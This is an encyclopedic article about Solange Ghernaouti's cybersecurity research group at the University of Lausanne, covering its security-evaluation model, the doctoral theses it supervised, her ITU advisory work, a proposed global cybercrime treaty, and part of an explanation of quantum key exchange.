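# The Swiss Cybersecurity Advisory and Research Group at the University of Lausanne

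## The group, its founder and its place at the university, 1987 to 2026

The computer scientist Solange Ghernaouti founded and directed the Swiss Cybersecurity Advisory and Research Group (SCARG) at the University of Lausanne, in French-speaking Switzerland. The group researched and gave advice on the security of digital systems. Ghernaouti worked at HEC Lausanne, the university's Faculty of Business and Economics, so the group was based among economists and management scholars. *A pioneer of cyberspace* (Brocard, 2017), a portrait of Ghernaouti in the Swiss National Science Foundation's magazine *Horizons*, called the group her research team, although the word "Swiss" in its name suggests a national body.

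Ghernaouti left the university at the end of 2024, after 37 years. The group's present state is uncertain, because the university did not mention it when announcing her departure, and profiles on other organisations' websites still list her as its director.

### From building networks to protecting them

Ghernaouti, born in Algeria in 1958 to French parents, began studying computing in the mid-1970s. According to Brocard, she paid her way with jobs that included care work and teaching mathematics, then set up a small company to develop software for clients. In 1986 she obtained a doctorate in computing and telecommunications under Guy Pujolle at the University of Paris VI, now part of Sorbonne University. HEC Lausanne appointed her professor in 1987, when she was 28. She was the first woman to hold that rank in the faculty, according to *Solange Ghernaouti honored* (2024), the University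 of Lausanne (UNIL) notice of her departure.

She first wrote about how to build networks. Her early books covered distributed applications (1990), client-server computing (1993) and, with Arnaud Dufour, local networks and telephony (1995). In 1998 she published a book on the strategy and engineering of network security. By 2013, when she published *Cyberpower*, she was also writing about crime and conflict between states.

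In 2001 Ghernaouti co-founded the first programme at Lausanne that several faculties ran together. It covered law, crime and the security of new technologies and led to a DEA, a French-style postgraduate diploma. In 2006, as Swiss universities were adopting bachelor's and master's degrees, the programme became a master's in law, crime and information technology security, which she directed at its launch.

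The mix of subjects makes sense because a single computer crime can involve several of them. If an intruder copies a firm's customer files, a technician has to find out how the intruder got in, and a lawyer has to know which offence this is and which court can hear it. Investigators need the system's logs in a form that a judge will accept, and a manager must decide whether to keep the business running on machines that may still be open to the attacker. People who know only their own part can easily ruin someone else's work, for instance by wiping the computer that holds the evidence.

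Igli Tashi, one of Ghernaouti's doctoral students, had this kind of mixed training. Swiss IT Magazine's *Information security evaluation* (2012), a notice of a book he wrote with Ghernaouti, credits him with a doctorate in information systems and a master's degree in "legal issues, crime and ICT security". The master's is very probably the Lausanne degree under a slightly different English name. At the time, he was a security and risk specialist at the consulting firm PwC. By 2017, Brocard reported, he headed computer security at the Vaud Cantonal Bank, in the university's canton.

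### What kind of group it was

The notice in Swiss IT Magazine is also early evidence of the group, since it describes Ghernaouti as "founder and director". The book appeared in 2011, but the magazine printed the notice in its twelfth issue of 2012. The group therefore existed by the end of 2012, but it is unclear how much earlier it was founded.

The group's staff, funding and formal status are no clearer. The magazine's notice, the university's 2024 announcement and the profiles of Ghernaouti elsewhere give no founding date, list of members, budget or legal form. The web address under her name in 2012 led to a page on the faculty's site under the initials SGH, which are hers (she then published as Ghernaouti-Hélie). By January 2014 the group had its own web domain, which appears at the foot of Ghernaouti (2014), a set of slides for a French association of cryptography and information-security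 reservists. This evidence, along with Brocard's phrase "research team", fits a professor's own team with a public name better than a department or institute with statutes, but that is an inference that a university document could overturn.

The group worked in a small field. In its *Cyber Security Research Overview* (2016), the Swiss Academy of Engineering Sciences (SATW), of which Ghernaouti is a member, estimated that Switzerland had about 321 professors of information and communications technology and that around 10 per cent of them, or some thirty people, worked on cybersecurity. The survey relied on institutions' own declarations, and SATW acknowledged that it had missed some. It also included several professors of law and security policy, so Lausanne was not the only place looking beyond engineering.

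In 2015 someone hacked the group's website. Brocard wrote that it was "apparently" Islamic State, but she gave no technical evidence, and attackers can sign with any name they like. She also did not report what the intruders changed or how they got in. She mentioned the hack straight after a remark that Ghernaouti's approach, which criticised large computer companies as well as criminals, won her few friends. This hints at a motive but does not establish one. Ghernaouti told the magazine that she had treated the hack as a lesson in security from the victim's side.

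### Four themes, and why a business faculty took them up

The group's work falls under four themes, which overlap a good deal.

Cybercrime is crime committed against computers and networks, or by means of them. Examples include breaking into a company's server and swindling someone by email. In her 2014 slides, Ghernaouti listed what a country needs to fight it: suitable laws, police and courts, trained people, working procedures and technical tools.

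Cyber risk is the likelihood and severity of harm from attacks on digital systems or from their failure, including accidental failure. Ghernaouti's undated essay *Le cyberespace* described cyberspace as a force that spreads risks across the world and is ruled by the market and its strongest players. She later gave the example of the power grid, which cannot run without digital systems that themselves need power.

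Security evaluation means judging against stated criteria how well an organisation protects its information. The group's best-known contribution to this field is the Information Security Assurance Assessment Model (ISAAM), the central method in Tashi and Ghernaouti's book.

Digital governance concerns the rules and institutions that determine who controls digital systems and data. According to Brocard, Ghernaouti was campaigning in 2017 for a "Geneva Declaration of Cyberspace", which would set out the rights of internet users and the limits of acceptable conduct online. She compared the task to protecting the climate, because in both cases one generation decides what the next will inherit. She raised the same concern in her advice to United Nations bodies and in her later statements on artificial intelligence.

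Managers, rather than engineers, have to decide how much an organisation should spend on protection, which of its assets most deserve it, and who answers for the result. Those decisions give a business school a reason to study security, though it is not an obvious subject for one. Cryptographers and network engineers already worked nearby at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology Lausanne (EPFL), whose campus adjoins the university's. The notice in Swiss IT Magazine argued that managers were making these decisions badly, and that executives thought about security only afterwards, out of fear or once a crisis had struck. It cited a PwC survey in which 37 per cent of chief information security officers, and 30 per cent of chief information officers, named executives' lack of a workable vision or understanding among the greatest obstacles to effective security.

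That figure needs some care, because the people who answered were those who ask executives for money, and PwC, which ran the survey, was Tashi's employer and sells advice on the subject. Still, others with less at stake in the book have since reached much the same view. The Swiss Finance Institute (SFI), a national centre for research and training in banking and finance, told company boards in *Hacking the Basics of Cybersecurity* that security is "a strategic concern" they should not simply leave to the IT department. In October 2026 the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the federal office for the subject, reported in a headline that cybercrime was becoming a business risk for small and medium-sized Swiss firms.

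The same page, NCSC's *hot topics* (2026), also shows that some attacks need little technology. That month the office received more than 50 reports of one WhatsApp fraud, in which the attacker poses as an acquaintance and asks the victim to vote in a competition. The link leads to a fake website, where a victim who enters a code or scans a QR code may hand over control of the account. The fraud need not exploit a software flaw, and better encryption would not stop it. Training, clear rules for staff and a prosecutor able to pursue the fraudster might, and a programme that teaches law and management alongside computing is a reasonable place to study all three.

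Brocard described Ghernaouti's projects as covering philosophical, social, economic and political questions along with technology and risk management. Work this broad is harder to test than a new cipher, which other researchers can try to break. How well the group handled this difficulty depends on the study, and its work on security evaluation is the fairest basis for judging it, because there the group set out to measure something.

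### Her departure, and what is known in 2026

On 15 November 2024, the university announced that Ghernaouti was leaving after 37 years of teaching, research and student support. It invited the public to her honorary lecture on 3 December, on crime and punishment in the age of artificial intelligence. The dean of HEC Lausanne, Marianne Schmid Mast, thanked her as a pioneer, both as the faculty's first woman professor and as a prominent voice on cybersecurity. In the announcement, the university already called her "honorary professor", a title Swiss universities give retired professors, so she may still be called "professor" without holding a post.

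It concerns her alone, however. UNIL named no successor and did not say whether anyone would take over her projects or the group's website.

Two profiles appear to contradict the notice. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), a foundation that trains diplomats and officers, lists Ghernaouti as an associate fellow, and its profile, *Prof. Solange Ghernaouti*, describes her as director of the group at the University of Lausanne. The Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime, a non-governmental organisation whose board she joined in 2017, also describes her as the group's director and a professor at Lausanne.

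Neither profile is dated. GCSP credits her with more than 25 books and more than 200 publications. Brocard counted 30 books in 2017, so the GCSP profile probably predates 2017. The Global Initiative's profile lists more than 30 books and 300 publications and names her as president of the SGH Foundation, a post she took up in 2018, so it must date from 2018 or later. It calls her simply "professor of the University of Lausanne", which suggests that it was written before she retired.

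These two profiles are weak evidence that Ghernaouti directs the group today, because old profiles tend to stay online when nobody has a reason to correct them. Her retirement is also weak evidence that the group has ended, since a professor can keep a group's name and website after leaving, and Ghernaouti had already built two other bases outside the university.

Ghernaouti signed the title page of *Cybersécurité & Intelligence artificielle* (Ghernaouti, 2023), the slides of a talk dated 23 October 2023, as director of the group, president of the SGH Foundation with its Cybermonde research institute, and founding partner of Heptagone Digital Risk Management & Security, a firm in Geneva. The Global Initiative spells out SGH as "Social Good for Humanity"; the letters are also, again, Ghernaouti's initials. The slides give separate web addresses for the group and the foundation, which suggests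 that the foundation existed alongside the group and had not replaced it. The firm's name suggests that it sold advice on cyber risk, a subject on which the group also advised, but the title page does not show how she divided the work between them.

The latest firm evidence that she held any of these three roles dates from October 2023, fourteen months before she left Lausanne. It is unconfirmed whether the group, the foundation and the firm were still active in December 2026, or whether she still led them.

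## 2004 to 2014: measuring how secure an organisation is

By 2008, Ghernaouti and her doctoral students were publishing work on how managers could tell whether their organisation's security measures worked. This is hard to judge because a year without known incidents may mean that the defences held, that nobody attacked, or that nobody noticed an attack. High spending also does not guarantee protection, since a company can buy an expensive product and set it up badly.

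The problem involves three kinds of work that people easily confuse. An invented clinic that keeps its patients' records on its own computers can illustrate them. Risk management means deciding which harms matter and how much. The clinic might conclude that losing its records for a day would endanger patients, while losing its website would only annoy them. Security management means running the protections, such as copying the records to a second machine every night. Assurance is evidence that the protections work, which the clinic can get by restoring last night's copy on a spare computer and checking that the records open.

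A clinic can do one of these well and fail at the others. It may rank its risks sensibly but forget to make backups, or make backups that nobody can restore. Tashi and Ghernaouti's 2011 book, *Information Security Evaluation: A Holistic Approach from a Business Perspective*, has a separate chapter on the difference between risk management and security management, before it discusses assurance.

### The model of 2011

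ISAAM, the book's assessment model, grew out of Tashi and Ghernaouti-Hélie's criticism of the usual frameworks and standards. In *A Security Assurance Model to Holistically Assess the Information Security Posture*, they objected that these treat the elements of security separately, although an organisation is only as secure as its weakest link. For example, one auditor may approve the network and another the staff contracts, without either seeing a gap between the two.

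To remedy this, they combined elements from several standards and bodies of good practice into one structure meant to cover all of security. An evaluator works through the structure, and the result of the assessment is the assurance.

The structure has four dimensions. In the ordinary sense of the words, the organisational dimension covers responsibilities and policies, and the functional dimension covers how protections operate from day to day. The human dimension covers what staff know and do, and the compliance dimension covers the laws, contracts and standards that bind the organisation.

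According to Doshi's *Review of the book "Information Security Evaluation A holistic Approach"*, the book treats each dimension in two layers. The first layer sets out the basics, such as the dimension's elements and the areas that need attention. In the second, the evaluator applies the model to identify the dimension's risks, processes and procedures. Each of the four chapters also offers a generic maturity model, which an organisation can use to define its own assessment. Maturity models generally rank a practice on a scale from low levels, where it depends on whoever happens to remember it, to high levels, where the organisation has written it down, checks it and corrects it.

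The evaluator also has to answer three questions, listed in the summary for Swiss IT Magazine: whether the security structure is resilient, meaning consistent across all the dimensions; whether the processes deliver what they should; and whether the programme fits the needs of the business. The second and third apply to each of the four dimensions, but the first only makes sense for all four together. Senior managers should be able to judge from the answers how far they can trust a single measure and the system as a whole.

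The word "maturity" is somewhat confusing here because the magazine summary uses it for the third question, about fit with the business, while in Doshi's account each dimension has its own maturity model. A practice can be well established and still fit the business badly. For example, a clinic that no longer uses paper files may still have an excellent procedure for guarding them.

Tashi and Ghernaouti cared more about whether an organisation's practices are consistent with each other than about whether they comply with any single standard. This makes practical sense, because a firm that follows one rule requiring long passwords and another requiring new ones every month may find its staff writing them on notes beside the screen.

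### A clinic graded on four dimensions

Suppose an evaluator finds that the invented clinic has sound technology but untrained staff, and grades it from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent). The findings and the scale are made up for this example. ISAAM has no separate technical dimension, so the technology counts here under the functional dimension.

| Dimension | What the evaluator finds | Grade |
|---|---|---|
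| Organisational | A named manager answers for security and has a budget | 4 |
| Functional | Encrypted records, up-to-date software, backups that restore | 5 |
| Human | No training; reception staff have no instructions for suspicious calls | 1 |
| Compliance | Contracts and record-keeping meet the law, with small gaps | 4 |

To arrive at the 1, the evaluator would start in the first layer by listing what belongs to the human dimension in a clinic, such as hiring, training and the reporting of odd requests. In the second layer, she would look for risks and procedures, and find that a receptionist does not know whether to give a password to a caller who claims to be the computer supplier. The clinic would also do badly on consistency, because its access rules assume trained staff.

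The four grades average 3.5, which looks respectable. A second clinic with grades of 4, 3, 4 and 3 has the same average but no comparable weakness. At the first clinic, an attacker can get a password with one phone call. The encryption will not stop him after that, because the system decrypts records for anyone who logs in as staff. The 5 for technology raises the average but does not block this attack.

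Reporting only the lowest grade would mislead in the other direction. If the clinic also required a code from the employee's own phone at every login, the password alone would not let the attacker in, and the lack of training would matter less. The weakest-link rule holds best when an attacker needs only one way in and can choose it. Where defences overlap, the evaluator has to know how they combine, and a board cannot learn this from a single number of either kind.

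### Praise, but no reported trial

Doshi, who taught computer engineering in India, reviewed the book for the website of the International Association for Cryptologic Research. He liked its structure, thought the framework could apply to organisations in general, and recommended the book to students and researchers. He suggested that a future edition add realistic case studies and discuss tools for putting the model into practice.

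Both suggestions concern the model's main weakness, which is that it may never have been tested in a real organisation. The chapters that Doshi said put ISAAM "to test" in the four dimensions apply it only on paper. Tashi and Ghernaouti called the method easy to implement and operate, but neither their summary nor Doshi's review names an organisation that had used it, and it is unconfirmed whether anyone has adopted it since. Private use is quite possible, given Tashi's job at PwC, and companies seldom publish their own weaknesses.

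A simple but useful trial would have two evaluators grade the same hospital separately to see whether they agree. Until someone does this, a grade may reflect the evaluator as much as the organisation. A slower and more demanding trial is needed to show whether a good grade is a sign of more than tidy paperwork. It would follow a number of organisations for several years and check whether those with better grades had fewer or less expensive incidents.

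The NCSC, a federal office, raised a broader doubt in an undated paper on testing and measuring security, writing that security is sometimes too complex to reduce to a few measurable and verifiable aspects. It discussed the Common Criteria, international standards that evaluators have used since around 2000 to certify computer products and their components. An organisation is harder to evaluate than a product because it hires people and changes suppliers during the evaluation, and the result goes out of date sooner.

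### Tashi's doctorate and the book

The title and date of Tashi's thesis are unconfirmed, so the papers that preceded the book are the best evidence of how his research developed.

In the earliest of these papers, *Efficient Security Measurements and Metrics for Risk Assessment*, Tashi and Ghernaouti-Hélie (2008) asked how a security manager can balance the cost of protections against the risks an organisation faces. They proposed metrics for an "Information Security Preparedness Level" to support decisions and make people accountable for security measures. The organisation would use these metrics as part of continuing improvement.

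By March 2009 the emphasis had moved. *A security management assurance model to holistically assess the information security posture* (2009), a paper for a conference in Fukuoka, proposed a structure covering every dimension of security, and then an assessment to provide evidence of thorough management. Its abstract closely resembles that of Tashi and Ghernaouti's later book chapter, including the mention of the weakest link. The model is recognisably ISAAM, two years before the book appeared. The book covered the four dimensions one at a time and addressed executives as well as specialists.

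Cost received less attention as this work developed. An executive whose organisation scores 1 on the human dimension will want to know what reaching a 3 would cost and how much harm it would prevent, but the authors' summary of ISAAM gives no method for working out either. Doctoral students at Lausanne returned to the economics of security after 2016.

### Sonna Momo's dashboards

ISAAM was designed to describe an organisation's security over a given period. Lambert Sonna Momo's 2009 thesis at HEC Lausanne, supervised by Ghernaouti, addressed how to keep such a description up to date. Its French title translates as "Developing dynamic information-security dashboards: an ontology-based approach".

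A security dashboard gives managers a few indicators, such as the share of computers that lack the latest software updates. The French state already had a method for building such dashboards, set out in a guide on the website of the national cybersecurity agency (ANSSI, 2004). The guide covers how indicators reach management, and its follow-up tasks include watching for changes in the organisation's context or objectives. Doing this by hand is tedious because one new server or supplier can change what several indicators mean.

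An ontology can do part of the work. In computing, an ontology is a formal description of a field that a program can reason with. Mansouri, of Hassan II University of Casablanca, listed its components as concepts, relationships and constraints. Suppose an ontology records that a certain server holds the payroll, and someone then discovers a flaw in that type of server. A program can follow the links, infer that salary data are at risk, and put a warning on the personnel director's dashboard. If nobody has recorded the links, a person has to work them out again after every change.

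Sonna Momo developed an approach to building dashboards in this way, but it is unclear whether he tried it in a working organisation or compared it with simpler methods. The usual difficulty is keeping the ontology up to date. If the payroll moves to another server and nobody records the change, the warning will refer to the wrong server.

Researchers still pursue the general idea. Mansouri's paper, accepted by a journal in December 2025, proposed an ontology-based framework for managing security risk that follows ISO/IEC 27002, an international catalogue of security measures. *Structuring Security* (2025), a survey of the field, described automatically building knowledge graphs (networks of linked facts) from raw security logs as an emerging key strategy. This would reduce the upkeep people have to do. This later work is evidence for the general approach, but not for the 2009 dashboards.

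### Data on other people's machines

Both an evaluator and a dashboard need access to an organisation's systems, but organisations were starting to move their data onto someone else's machines. In *A Confluence of Risks*, a thesis that took him five years, David Simms (2014) asked how an organisation can still control its data after such a move and show that it obeys the law. The university's repository, SERVAL, lists Ghernaouti as the thesis director but omits Simms, whose name is on the title page of the stored text. Tashi, by then at the security company Kudelski Security, sat on the jury.

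Simms dealt with unstructured data, big data and cloud hosting together. Unstructured data are emails, reports and other material without the fixed fields of a database. Big data are very large collections, often from several outside sources, and cloud hosting means renting storage or computing power on a provider's machines. Each makes the others harder to manage. A hospital can find a patient in its database with one search, but the same name may also be in old emails and on a doctor's laptop, and the hospital cannot protect or delete data it has not found. If it then sends everything to a cloud provider, it still has duties towards the patient, even though it may never see the machines that hold the data.

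Simms reviewed research, standards and law, and surveyed practice in Switzerland. He compared the Swiss survey with a 2012 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and ISACA, an association of IT auditors and security professionals. *Structured and Unstructured Data in the Cloud* (Simms and Ghernaouti-Hélie, 2013), presented at a workshop in Barcelona, had already given a Swiss perspective on readiness. The thesis gives the Swiss survey's population as 43. With at most 43 answers, each one shifts a percentage by at least 2.3 points, so the survey can show what some Swiss organisations were doing but is a poor basis for national figures.

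The resulting framework follows data from discovery to outside hosting. The organisation first finds out what data it holds and where, including on backup media and portable drives. It then considers the legal, operational and technical risks and assigns responsibilities. Next it selects and cleans the data to be moved, decides what will happen to the local copies, and checks that the transfer was complete and accurate. The framework also includes steps for informing regulators and the people whom the data describe. Once the provider has the data, the organisation tracks incidents and service quality, and periodically seeks "comfort" about the provider's security.

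Auditors use "comfort" to mean assurance, and Simms allowed for it to come from third parties as well as from the organisation's own procedures. Third parties provide much of it in the cloud. The invented clinic could test its backups on a spare computer, but a small customer of a large cloud company often has to rely on a report from an auditor hired by the provider.

He devoted a chapter to the merits and limits of his proposal. The proposal took the perspective of audit and internal control (the checks an organisation builds into its own routines), and he intended it to support managers rather than prescribe what they must do. He listed a "walkthrough or implementation" among future activities, which suggests that no organisation had yet worked through the framework from start to finish. Simms (2015) returned to internal controls in *Big Data, Unstructured Data, and the Cloud*. Parts of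 the thesis are now out of date, as he expected when he planned for updates. It discusses the European Union's Data Protection Directive, which the General Data Protection Regulation replaced in 2018, so anyone using the framework now would have to redo the legal steps.

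## 2004 to 2018: advice on cybercrime and European research projects

Ghernaouti advised governments on national cybersecurity while her doctoral students studied how an organisation could judge its own security. Her best-documented advice was for the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations telecommunications agency in Geneva.

### A guide for developing countries

Ghernaouti wrote ITU's *Cybersecurity guide for developing countries* (2006) with Alexander Ntoko, who supervised the project for the agency. Several colleagues helped her, including Tashi, then a postgraduate assistant, who worked on the pages about spam and on a summary of internet law. The third edition (Ghernaouti-Hélie, 2009) ran to 165 pages.

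Ghernaouti feared that poorer countries would narrow the digital divide but create what she called a security divide, by putting hospitals and tax offices online without being able to protect them. A government in this position may also come to depend on foreign firms that both decide what protection it needs and supply it.

She told governments to begin with laws suited to computer crime, and with police and courts able to apply them. Existing laws covered much of what criminals did online, so a shortage of trained investigators could matter more than a shortage of laws. Each country also needed a centre to warn of attacks and coordinate the response, though countries in a region could share the resources for one. Governments should make suppliers build simple, verifiable security into their products and avoid handing the management of their own security to outsiders they could not control.

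None of this works well in one country alone. Suppose a thief in one country uses a hijacked computer in a second to empty a bank account in a third. Police in the third country need the hijacked computer's records before someone overwrites them, and the records may lead only to another hijacked machine. Ghernaouti warned that slow answers to requests for such records make it almost impossible to identify the culprit. If the second country has no law against computer crime, its police may have no grounds to help. She called such countries digital safe havens, by analogy with tax havens.

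The guide left unclear which security measures a government should pay for first. Ghernaouti conceded that nobody could readily say how much security earns an organisation, or how much a lack of it costs indirectly. She also drew many of her legal examples from Switzerland, France and the European Union, whose courts and regulators a very poor country may not be able to match. Some of the detail is now dated, such as a June 2005 survey in which phishing, where a fraudster poses as a bank or other trusted body to obtain passwords, made up only 1.4 per cent of spam.

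### The Global Cybersecurity Agenda

In May 2007 the ITU launched the Global Cybersecurity Agenda, a framework for cooperation between countries. That October it convened a panel of about a hundred experts under Stein Schjolberg, a Norwegian judge. *A Global Treaty on Cybersecurity and Cybercrime* (Schjolberg and Ghernaouti-Helie, 2011) reprints his final report, which lists Ghernaouti as joint leader of two of the panel's five strands. She led the work on capacity building with Ivar Tallo of the United Nations Institute for Training and Research, and the work on organisational structures with Taïeb Debbagh, a senior Moroccan official.

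The strand leaders were volunteers and members paid their own expenses, so they did not depend on the ITU for money. Schjolberg saw this as a reason to regard their advice as impartial, but some members still had a commercial interest because they worked for companies that sold security or telecommunications equipment.

Capacity building means giving a country the skills, institutions and laws it needs to manage its own cybersecurity. ITU (2007) set the panel the goal of developing a global strategy to build up both people and institutions. A country that buys equipment for recovering deleted files gains little if no investigator can use it or no judge will accept the results. Ghernaouti wanted training for everyone from schoolchildren to prosecutors, and warned that awareness campaigns alone would not change people's behavior. She also admitted that nobody had a real method for designing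 a "culture of cybersecurity" or for checking whether one worked.

For national strategies, her chapter in the 2011 treaty book adapts material from the book on evaluation that she wrote with Tashi. In this approach, a government first decides which systems and data matter most and how secure each should be, then sets policy, and only then chooses safeguards. Like ISAAM, the approach takes account of people, daily operations and compliance. The adapted material is direct evidence that the group's research informed its advice, although no one had yet reported a trial of the method.

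Some panel members wanted no mention of the Council of Europe's 2001 Convention on Cybercrime, usually called the Budapest Convention, and members also disagreed over a proposal for the ITU to hold a global conference. Global Partners Digital (2018), an organisation that works on internet policy, reported that member states later limited the ITU's role, telling it in 2014 to concentrate on the technical and development sides of cybersecurity. Training fits within those limits much more easily than writing criminal law does.

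ITU was still calling on Ghernaouti for help with the Agenda more than a decade after the panel finished. In a paper for its 2021 Council, it thanked her for her part in drafting guidelines on how the agency should use the Agenda, and named the group alongside her. ITU's *Draft information document for guidelines for utilization of the Global Cybersecurity Agenda* (2022) again credits her support, along with that of Schjolberg and Noboru Nakatani.

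### A treaty for cyberspace

Schjolberg and Ghernaouti went beyond guidelines in 2009, when they published a proposal for a global agreement under the United Nations. A second edition followed in 2011. The University of Lausanne's repository lists that edition as *A Global Protocol on Cybersecurity and Cybercrime*, with the same ISBN as the *Treaty*, so both titles refer to the same book.

Ghernaouti signed the part on security policy. The draft articles and the legal commentary are unsigned, but Schjolberg was a judge and had led the panel's legal work, so he probably wrote most of them.

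Twelve of the draft's 23 articles define offences. Eight of these follow the Budapest Convention, and the other four were additions. The eight cover breaking into a computer, intercepting private data, damaging data, disrupting a system, dealing in tools for any of these, forgery, fraud and child pornography.

| Added offence | What it would punish | Model or origin |
|---|---|---|
| Identity theft | Using someone else's identifying details for gain, to cause loss or to help commit a crime | United States and Norwegian law |
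| Massive, coordinated attacks | Disabling critical communications so badly that, for example, public health or banking suffers | The ITU panel's recommendations |
| Terrorism and the gravest cyberattacks | Public provocation, recruitment and training | A Council of Europe convention of 2005 |
| Preparatory acts | Preparing a tool or condition especially suited to cybercrime | Precedents in Swedish and Chinese law |

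They left out the Budapest Convention's article on copyright, because many countries, especially in Asia, had no tradition of such laws. Each country could decide whether to make spam and phishing separate offences.

Schjolberg and Ghernaouti called the Budapest Convention a historic milestone, but its drafters had based it on the crimes and terminology of the late 1990s, before botnets (networks of hijacked computers under one person's control) became a common tool. They found that most non-European regions on the ITU panel regarded the convention as a European text and always would. By January 2011, 30 states had ratified it and another 17 had signed without ratifying, but Russia had done neither.

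Ghernaouti saw a further gap between criminal law and the law of war. A company under attack from a machine abroad might break into that machine and switch it off. This is active defence, which means acting against the attacker rather than only protecting one's own systems, and in criminal law it may itself count as illegal access. In *Menaces, conflits dans le cyberespace et cyberpouvoir*, Ghernaouti (2011) pointed out that military doctrine includes both active defence and retaliation, which laws against cybercrime tend to forbid. The treaties on war did not suit attacks in which no one crosses a border on the ground and the attackers stay hidden.

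She also wanted a permanent body for cyberspace that could deal with failures and accidents as well as attacks, and she compared it to the International Atomic Energy Agency. The treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons was no use in preventing the Fukushima accident of March 2011, which was not an act of war, but the agency had a clear role in coordinating the follow-up and working out preventive measures.

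The 2011 book proposed an international court for cybercrime. It could be a branch of the International Criminal Court in Singapore, where Interpol planned to open a centre employing about 300 people. The International Criminal Court steps in when a country is unwilling or unable to prosecute, so in principle a branch could reach criminals in a safe haven. However, its jurisdiction depends on states joining, and a government that shelters attackers has a strong reason not to join. Schjolberg and Ghernaouti suggested a special tribunal as an alternative. The UN Security Council created the tribunals for Rwanda and the former Yugoslavia by resolution, without needing states to join, but any permanent member can veto such a resolution.

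### Surveillance and duplication

People worried about state surveillance could object to many of the powers in the draft. Police could order a company to preserve specified data for up to 90 days, and could renew the order. They could search computers, record in real time who was communicating with whom, and, for serious offences, intercept the content. They could also require the service provider to keep this secret.

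The draft addresses this in Article 15, which requires safeguards that protect human rights and respect proportionality. These include, "as appropriate", supervision by a judge or another independent body and limits on how long a power lasts. The draft also does not require general data retention, under which providers store everybody's traffic records in case the police want them later. A preservation order covers only data that the police specify.

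These limits are real, but they depend on each country's own law. Where judges are independent, a prosecutor would have to justify an interception to a judge who could refuse it, but a government that controls its judges could use the same powers and still formally satisfy the treaty's safeguards. Ghernaouti had called for checks and balances against abuses of power in the 2006 guide, and she wrote in the treaty book that large-scale digital surveillance threatened freedom of speech and that people needed to know who controls security. The draft does not resolve the conflict between those warnings and the powers it would create.

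The article on preparatory acts raises a narrower problem for security testers, who write programs that break into systems to find weaknesses. It covers tools "especially suitable to commit a cybercrime" and, unlike the article on misuse of devices, does not expressly protect authorised testing. Its only safeguard is the general condition that the person acted "without right". An honest tester might well win in court, but would have less explicit legal protection.

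One objection was that the proposed treaty would duplicate the Budapest Convention, which already covered two-thirds of its offences. The ITU panel had itself recommended that countries complete their ratification of the convention or consider joining it, and a second treaty could give governments an excuse to wait. Schjolberg and Ghernaouti answered that their text should work alongside regional agreements, and that countries which would never join a European convention needed something they could accept. They left out the convention's rule on access to data stored across borders, which some states opposed.

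Russia's position soon supported their claim that the Budapest Convention would not become universal. Virus Bulletin's *A global treaty on online threats* (2012) reported that Ernest Chernukhin, a Russian foreign ministry official, told a Council of Europe conference that his country did not find the convention acceptable. The magazine took him to mean that the world needed a new treaty that also covered how states respond to each other's conduct online. A new treaty might not satisfy everyone either, since states that disagree about surveillance and sovereignty will bring the same disagreement to any negotiation.

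### From a treaty to a declaration

The United Nations adopted a convention on cybercrime in December 2024, fifteen years after the proposal first appeared. Schjolberg had tried to shape it with *Proposal for a UN Convention on Cybercrime*, in which he told the drafting committee that more than 125 countries had signed or ratified various conventions, declarations and guidelines, and that the result was fragmentation. His submission is not evidence that the committee used the proposal.

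Similar articles in the two texts would not show influence on the 2024 convention, because an offence such as illegal access could have come from the Budapest Convention in both cases. The four added offences and the international court are a better comparison, although other people had also argued for some of these. No influence on the 2024 convention is confirmed, and neither is its entry into force by December 2026.

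Schjolberg and Ghernaouti had meanwhile become open to something less than a treaty. In a March 2016 foreword, reprinted in Schjolberg (2019), he called for a global "Convention or Declaration". A year later, Brocard reported that Ghernaouti was campaigning for her Geneva Declaration of Cyberspace. A declaration is usually a statement of principles that is not legally binding, which makes it easier for governments to accept but also easier to ignore. It might still give campaigners and courts a standard to cite. It is unconfirmed whether any government took up Ghernaouti's idea.

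### Crime as an instrument of power

Ghernaouti wanted one framework for crime and conflict because she thought both relied on the same people and tools. In her 2011 article she described mercenaries who practise on civilian targets. The crimes earn them money and experience, which raises the price they can charge a state. An army that hires them gets skills it did not have to teach, and can more easily deny involvement.

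She developed the theme in *Cyberpower*, a 472-page book. According to the publisher's summary (EPFL Press, 2013), power belongs to those who can control information networks, respond to attacks and keep their own systems secure, and both criminal and lawful organisations can have it. Her French book on cybercrime was published in 2009 with a subtitle about "the visible and the invisible". The second edition, published in 2017, was titled *La cybercriminalité: les nouvelles armes du pouvoir* ("the new weapons of power"). The book won a prize at the International Forum on Cybersecurity in Lille in January 2018.

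*Cyber sécurité* (Ghernaouti, 2014), a talk for French reservists, placed civil security and military defence on a continuum, with threats running from online incivility through crime and espionage to conflict between states. The same theft can fall at different points on this continuum. If someone copies the plans of a power station's control system and sells them to a competitor, the theft is industrial espionage, but if the buyer is a foreign army, it may be preparation for an attack. The investigator who opens the case cannot know which it is.

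She was less convincing on how to measure this power. She suggested that China, with 477 million internet users in March 2011, could rank first in the world if the number of potential fighters reflected a country's strength and if all those users felt equally patriotic. Neither condition is likely to hold. One of her own examples, Stuxnet, the worm discovered in 2010 that harmed Iranian nuclear installations, required specialists who understood industrial machinery rather than large numbers of people.

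Her account of deterrence has a similar problem. She argued that states refrain from massive attacks because others could respond in kind, but she also stressed how hard it is to prove who launched an attack. A threat to retaliate works poorly against an attacker who expects to stay anonymous. She did call her comparison with nuclear deterrence exaggerated, and her other proposal, making systems more resistant to attack, doesn't depend on identifying the attacker.

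### Three European projects

The group also took part in European research. Lausanne was a partner in SECOQC, a project that ran from 2004 to 2008 and aimed to develop a network for secure communication based on quantum cryptography.

Quantum cryptography addresses the old problem of exchanging a secret encryption key when someone may be listening. Suppose a hospital wants to share a key with a laboratory. In the best-known method, the hospital sends single particles of light, each carrying a 0 or a 1 in one of two codings, upright or diagonal. The laboratory does not know which coding the hospital used, so it picks one at random for each particle. If it picks the right one, it reads the correct bit; otherwise it gets a random result. Afterwards the two sides tell each other which codings they used, but not the bits, and keep only the bits for which the codings matched.

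An eavesdropper also has to guess the coding, and physics prevents her from making a perfect copy of an unknown particle to examine later. Half the time she guesses wrong, and her measurement disturbs the particle. The laboratory misreads disturbed particles half the time. If she measures every particle, she causes errors in about a quarter of the bits the two sides keep (½ × ½ = ¼).

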